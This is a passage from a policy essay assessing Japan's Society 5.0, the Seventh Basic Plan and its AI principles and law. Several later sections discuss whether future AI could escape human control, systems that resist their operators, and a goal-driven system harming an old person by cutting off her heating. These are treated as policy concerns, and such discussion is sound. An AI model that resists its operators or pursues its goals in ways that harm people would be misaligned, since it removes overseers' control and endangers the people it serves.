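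Most of the case, however, relies on association. Zuboff's main evidence concerns Google and Facebook. McLaren does not trace any public money to Hitachi, examine a contract, or compare the rules on selling data in a Japanese smart city with those elsewhere. Hitachi makes trains and power systems, so its support for a plan to improve them is not suspicious in itself. To show capture, a critic would need a decision that favored Hitachi over the public interest, and McLaren does not offer one.

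### The Seventh Basic Plan

The Seventh Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopted on 27 March 2026, can be used to test the charge of techno-nationalism. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi described science and technology as "the source of our national strength" (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Council for Science, Technology and Innovation*, 2026). She wants Japan to rank third in the world for top-level papers within ten years.

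The government aims to invest ¥60 trillion over five years. The Cabinet Office explains that ¥45 trillion of this follows the old way of counting and the rest comes from other funds and policy tools, so ¥45 trillion is the fairer comparison with the Fifth Plan's ¥26 trillion. Jiji Press's *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (2026) reports that the target for combined public and private investment rises from ¥120 trillion to ¥180 trillion.

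*The Cabinet Approved 7th Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan* (2026), from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), lists the plan's six "national strategic technology areas": AI and advanced robotics, quantum technology, semiconductors and communications, biotechnology and healthcare, fusion energy, and space. Ministries will support these from research through to use. For the first time, a Basic Plan also ties science to national security. Universities and national institutes will get new centres for "dual-use" research, which has both civilian and military uses, and a new think tank will identify technologies that matter for economic security. The OECD adds that Japan will be selective about international collaboration rather than uniformly open. It also places GENIAC, a programme that helps Japanese developers build generative AI, under the plan's mandate.

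The Seventh Plan is industrial policy by any ordinary definition, and its language of national strength is techno-nationalist. It is again organised around a list of fields, whereas the Fourth and Fifth Plans were organised around problems.

The security chapter and the selective approach to foreign partners are new. Critics could say that the government has finally admitted what Society 5.0 was for, and in 2016 it did already want to lead the world and prefer systems that would help industry compete. But if Society 5.0 had been the same policy under a softer name, there would have been less to change. A government that needed a vague name to conceal industrial policy would also probably not publish a list of six technologies.

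The documents fit better with a social vision that was real but weak. The Cabinet Office's innovation strategy for 2025 covers closer links with economic security in the main text and puts the policies for achieving Society 5.0 in an annex. This suggests priorities but doesn't prove neglect, since the annex may hold much of the detail. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation's January 2026 draft of the Seventh Plan has one chapter on strategic technologies and another on national security, but only one section of the first chapter on "the future society to aim for". In July the council opened its draft strategy for the year with a slogan about turning research power into national power.

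The social aims remain. In its summary of the Seventh Plan, the Cabinet Office still promises well-being for each person and lives that are rich, vigorous and full of hope, but it now also describes a society in which national security is assured. The agriculture ministry, in its *Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries Research Innovation Strategy 2026*, says that the government chose its national strategic technologies partly for their potential to solve social problems. These technologies include gene editing to speed up the breeding of new crops. JEITA, the electronics industry's association, still calls digital technology the key to achieving Society 5.0.

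The government can evidently set firm numerical targets when it wants to. JST lists targets of 20,000 doctoral degrees a year, 30,000 long-term research stays abroad over five years, and about 13,000 ambitious research projects, double the present number. If Society 5.0 had included a comparable target for the hours that family carers work, or for the number of old people living without help, a later cabinet would have had to keep it or openly drop it. Without one, security could replace Society 5.0 as the leading priority with little political damage.

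### The case for strategic investment

Calling a policy industrial policy is not in itself a criticism. According to JST's account, the government thinks it has to choose technologies because discoveries reach the market faster than they used to, and other countries have sharply increased their research spending and are trying to control key technologies. In Japan, investment in universities has stayed flat and the number of highly cited papers has stalled. Jun Suzuki, an adviser at the chemicals company Teijin, argues in the same account that the state should help to create markets, support domestic firms until they reach a certain size, and accept that some investments will fail.

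Moss's brief is critical, but it helps this case. If the trouble with Society 5.0 is that foreign companies own the technology, one remedy is for Japan to build its own. That remedy would not satisfy McLaren, because the money would strengthen firms like Hitachi. A government cannot easily meet both criticisms.

Japan's own record is mixed, as the integrated-circuit and Fifth Generation projects showed. The six areas are broad enough to avoid the narrow focus of the Fifth Generation project, but support "from research through to use" means officials will eventually have to back particular products. Suzuki is right that they should tolerate failure, but they also need a way to recognise it and stop funding products that fail.

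The sharpest objection in the Japanese press came from an editorial in Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, published in English by Japan Press Weekly as *Gov’t science and technology plan may involve further utilization of universities for military purposes* (2026). The editorial warns that the government may draw universities into military work. It also blames flat funding for the decline of Japanese research, as the government does. Takaichi has promised more money for basic research, including the general grants that universities can spend as they choose. That money would leave scientists some freedom to ignore the list of six, but if most of the increase goes to strategic and dual-use projects, laboratories short of funds will find it hard to refuse them.

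## Whether Society 5.0 takes the risks of AI seriously

In 2018 the Cabinet Office set up a council to write ethical principles for AI. Its members debated whether to prohibit military uses but left the ban out. Such a ban would make the new centres for dual-use research harder to justify. Wright describes the debate in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* and accuses the government of "ethics-washing on a national scale". Ethics-washing means using ethical principles to look responsible, or to delay regulation, without changing what anyone does.

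Critics who call Japan's approach to AI weak have different dangers in mind. Wright worries about harms that already exist, such as discrimination against women. McLaren fears that people who depend on AI will lose the ability to judge for themselves. Many people in the wider debate about AI worry that humans could lose control of very capable systems. Wright's complaint partly conflicts with that worry, because he thinks talk of future dangers helps officials overlook present harms.

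### How Japan wrote its AI principles

Wright read official reports and policy documents from 2014 to 2023. In 2021 he also held interviews of about an hour each with three experts who had sat on the committees.

His account begins with a competition that the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the country's leading association of AI researchers, held among its members to design a journal cover. The editors chose a picture of a robot maid in the form of a young woman, with a broom in one hand and a book in the other. Many people, including Robertson, found it sexist. Arisa Ema, a member who studies science and society, then persuaded the association to set up an ethics committee.

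The committee's 2017 guidelines listed fairness as a value but did not mention sexism or gender discrimination. The chair told members there was no pressing plan to check research against the guidelines, and one committee member said the aim was to reassure the public that researchers "are not mad scientists". The association had answered a complaint about its own conduct as if the public had misunderstood its work.

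The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications convened its own group, the Conference toward AI Network Society, in October 2016. One interviewee told Wright that the name included "network" because three ministries were competing for control of AI. Networks belonged to the communications ministry, while AI as an industry would have gone to the economy ministry and AI as a technology to the science ministry. Another interviewee traced the phrase to a Japanese way of thinking in which people and machines depend on each other. The rivalry is the more believable explanation, but only one interviewee gave it.

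The group's 2017 guidelines for AI developers contain nine principles, including transparency, privacy, safety and "controllability". The drafters wrote that it was "NOT appropriate" to treat them as a step towards regulation. In March 2019 the Cabinet Office council combined these with later guidelines on using AI to form the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which restate the goal of Society 5.0 and promise a world that transcends borders, race, gender and age. Ema reported that only 13.8 per cent of the people who created these principles were women.

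The military ban would have drawn on Article Nine of the constitution, in which Japan renounces war. According to an interviewee who sat on the council, the other members hesitated mostly because the subject was too political for an official document. They also wanted principles that both the United States and China could accept, which is understandable, since a text that either country rejected could not have become a world standard. But the council gave up a clear prohibition, and most of what it kept was general enough for almost any government to sign.

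### The charge of ethics-washing

Wright partly blames ELSI ("ethical, legal and social implications"), a method that began as a programme attached to the Human Genome Project in the United States in 1990 and that Japanese policymakers took up in the 2000s. Under ELSI, engineers develop a technology, and specialists in ethics and law then study its effects. The Fifth Basic Plan follows this order when it calls for ethical guidelines "as and when necessary" in response to advances in research. Wright objects that the method puts ethics after engineering and makes it subordinate. In the care home he studied, for example, an ELSI project might have asked how to make residents comfortable with the lifting machine. Asking carers earlier whether they wanted such a machine might have saved the money.

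The documents support much of his case. The principles had no means of enforcement, and the bodies that promoted diversity did not practise it. The government's ¥100 billion Moonshot research programme, which aims to free people from the limits of body and brain by 2050, had nine programme managers, all of them Japanese men. The government chose these people and could easily have chosen differently, though the composition of a committee does not settle whether its principles are good.

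The three interviews are useful evidence of how the drafters worked, and without them the story of the military ban might not be known. They are weaker evidence of what the government intended, because the interviewees were expert advisers, not ministers. They also cannot show whether the principles changed anything in practice. Wright did not interview companies or compare AI products from before and after 2019, so he has shown that the principles were unenforceable but not that every firm ignored them.

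The drafters announced in capitals that they were not regulating, so it is hard to accuse them of deceiving anyone. The economy ministry argued that fixed rules cannot keep up with technology, and that the state should set goals such as privacy and fair competition and let firms find ways to meet them. A detailed law from 2017 would indeed not have covered chatbots. In its national AI strategy of June 2019, the government promised to remove obstacles to AI, and the private sector was to comply with the *Social Principles*. The approach therefore depended on companies cooperating voluntarily.

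Defenders can also point to Japan's influence abroad. All three interviewees said that the Japanese guidelines had helped shape the OECD's AI principles of May 2019. The G20's principles, which more than 50 governments have accepted, followed a month later on the same model. The interviewees were judging their own work and had some reason to rate it highly. They also said that they had assembled the Japanese texts from existing foreign ones, including those of two American organisations, the engineers' association IEEE and the Future of Life Institute. Japan probably did help to spread an international consensus, which took diplomatic skill, but this is not evidence that any developer became more careful.

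### Dependence on AI

McLaren objects to Society 5.0 even if it works as planned, so enforceable principles would not answer the objection. McLaren imagines a pizza arriving at someone's door before they have consciously decided to order it. McLaren argues that people develop intellectually and morally by overcoming obstacles, and that a society that removes the obstacles would leave them like children, dependent on the AI, in "one huge retirement village". Bruno Salgues, who wrote a book on Society 5.0, expects distraction to become an important activity because it will prevent boredom. McLaren finds it telling that Salgues does not treat this as a problem.

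McLaren's worry has some basis in the Fifth Plan, which promises to meet each need precisely. The Hitachi and University of Tokyo researchers share part of that worry.

But not every obstacle helps people grow. An old man whose bed calls an ambulance has not lost a chance to grow, and he may be able to keep living at home because of it. The Hitachi and University of Tokyo researchers expect assistive technology to make people less dependent on others, which is likely for someone with a disability. McLaren's argument is much stronger when a machine takes over a judgement that people need to practise, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a town's decision about its streets. Researchers could test this by comparing how well people decide after a year with AI advice and a year without it. McLaren relies instead on research into earlier digital media and on Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel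 that offers a warning but no evidence.

### Who stays in control

The 2017 guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence end with the odd provision that AI itself should follow them, so that it can become "a member or a quasi-member of society". The ministry left this idea out of its own guidelines, but it raises the question of what "human-centred" means if machines are members of society too.

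Gladden (2019), in *Who Will Be the Members of Society 5.0?*, sees an "apparent paradox" in the government's promise of a more human-centred society that also surrounds people with robots and AI systems that learn, decide and act with growing independence. Gladden sorts the future members into six kinds, including ordinary people, genetically engineered people, groups whose brains are linked by implants, and humanlike robots. Each kind has a counterpart in earlier societies, which made room for ghosts and saints, clans and companies, and dogs and horses. Gladden concludes that the mixture is "nothing new" from an anthropological point of view, and that Society 5.0 can include all these members and still be human-centred.

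These precedents show that people can share a society with nonhuman members, but they are less useful for understanding the balance of power between them. Dogs and horses never threatened to take control from people, whereas Gladden accepts that some machines may exceed the people they serve in intellectual and social ability. Many people believed that gods and saints were more powerful than humans, but those beings could affect society only through what believers did.

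The word "human-centred" can mean that people benefit or that people decide. If machines ran everything well and kept people comfortable, society would be human-centred only in the first sense. Harayama, who helped to draft the Fifth Plan, seems to want people to decide as well. Gladden quotes her hope that "we humans" will "remain central actors".

One of the people who drafted the ministry's guidelines told Wright that the computer scientists in the group argued that humans would not be able to control AI in the future, while the legal scholars said that they must. The group settled on abstract, non-binding wording that both sides could accept.

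Japan deserves credit for including "controllability" and "safety" among the guidelines' principles in 2017, when few governments had written any AI principles. But the computer scientists thought control would be impossible, which weakens this defence of the guidelines. The useful question was therefore what a developer should do with a system that nobody can control, and an abstract principle let the group avoid it. Neither word appeared in the headings of the *Social Principles* in 2019, though "security" covers some of the same ground.

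Wright does not pursue this point. In a note, he endorses the view that talk of an existential threat from future AI distracts from the harm that present systems do. This is a fair criticism of the researchers' association, which wrote a rule for robots that did not exist but not for the editors who chose the cover. It fits the ministry's group less well. According to the interviewee, its members dealt with discrimination and uncontrollable machines in the same vague way, rather than letting the machines distract them from discrimination.

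McLaren comes closer to a complaint about control, describing humanity as handing over "its autonomy and agency to a machine intelligence". But in this account, people give up control for comfort, and companies profit. Neither McLaren nor Wright examines whether Society 5.0 is ready for the separate problem of a system that resists its operators or does something they never intended.

Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent, replies in Asia Times that this fear belongs to a Western debate about machines with minds of their own. He argues that in Society 5.0, AI is a service inside the feedback loop, and people and institutions decide what the system is for. AI may control vehicles or balance energy demand, but only with authority people have delegated to it. Abilities are also spread across many specialised systems, so no single AI has to be generally intelligent.

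Krikke describes the design accurately, and a collection of narrow systems is probably easier to supervise than one very capable system. But he describes what officials intend, and the worry about control is about systems that depart from those intentions. A system given a good goal, such as cutting energy use, could still cause harm by switching off heating that an old woman needs. General-purpose models are also now common, and firms build them into other products, so Krikke's specialised systems could come to depend on them.

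Japanese policy also sometimes fits society to AI, rather than fitting AI to ends that people have already set. In the *Social Principles*, the council called for an "AI-Ready Society", meaning "a society adapted to the use of AI". The government is now pursuing something similar. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* that it plans to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules to make room for AI. Many of these rules may well be out of date, but it is easier to believe that people are directing the technology when officials also ask which rules should become stricter.

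### What the AI law requires

Japan's newer AI policy is not limited to Society 5.0, but it is the best test of whether the government has moved beyond principles. The Diet passed an AI law in May 2025. According to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), the law is mainly meant to promote the use of AI. It lets the state investigate AI service providers and give them guidance, but it imposes no duties on them that carry a penalty.

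Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026) describes a paper that a Cabinet Office working group discussed on 18 November 2026. The group reported that some companies, which it did not name, had not cooperated with state inquiries under the AI law. This is awkward for supporters of voluntary cooperation. Wright had complained in 2023 that Japan's approach had no means of enforcement, and the government's own advisers found the same weakness.

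The AI Basic Plan, which the government drew up under the law in December 2025, does not fill the gap, because it guides the government's own policy and a developer who ignores it breaks no rule. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that a draft revision from June 2026 stresses cyberattacks that exploit AI, with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, and promises closer cooperation with foreign governments and developers.

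Takaichi's government settled the draft of the second plan on 10 July. In remarks that day, published by the Prime Minister's Office, she promised to review the AI law and strengthen the AI Safety Institute so that the state could evaluate powerful models itself. She spent more time on investment in robots and industry-specific AI.

The binding duties are still proposals. On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill to amend the law, but the government has yet to submit it to the Diet. Under the working group's paper, providers of highly capable AI would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer the state's requests for information. The duties would also apply to foreign providers with enough users in Japan. The group was concerned about cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, nuclear or similar weapons, and AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption.

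The last of these is close to the worry about control that the 2017 drafters left unresolved. If the Diet passes the bill, Japan's first AI duties backed by penalties will concern the most advanced systems. Wright might see this as confirmation that officials pay more attention to dramatic dangers than to everyday ones. The working group rejected a general law on AI risks and left other problems to existing laws and guidelines, so the amendment would not help a woman treated unfairly by a hiring program. But AI-assisted cyberattacks are already happening, so it is no longer fair to call all concern about advanced AI a distraction from present harm.

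The companies disagreed about how much the state should regulate AI. Anthropic's Japanese branch told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported clear rules and state supervision for developers of the most advanced models. It also asked that reports to the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched through the G7 in 2023 to coordinate discussion of generative AI, count towards any legal duty to report. Japan's diplomacy may therefore yet be of practical use at home. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed imposing duties on companies before they release a model. The group's paper meets several of the companies' requests, including protection for trade secrets and consistency with foreign rules.

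It also says that regulating the development or use of AI as such would not be appropriate, and that the policy of promoting AI to strengthen Japan's competitiveness need not change. The government must still decide how capable a model has to be before the duties apply, and how large the penalties will be. The European Union can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide sales or €15 million. In Japan, a company that neglected safety would face a penalty only if it also refused a request for a report or disobeyed the state's instructions. That may be enough to make companies answer questions, which some have so far declined to do, but it gives weaker protection against a failure that does most of its damage before officials request anything.
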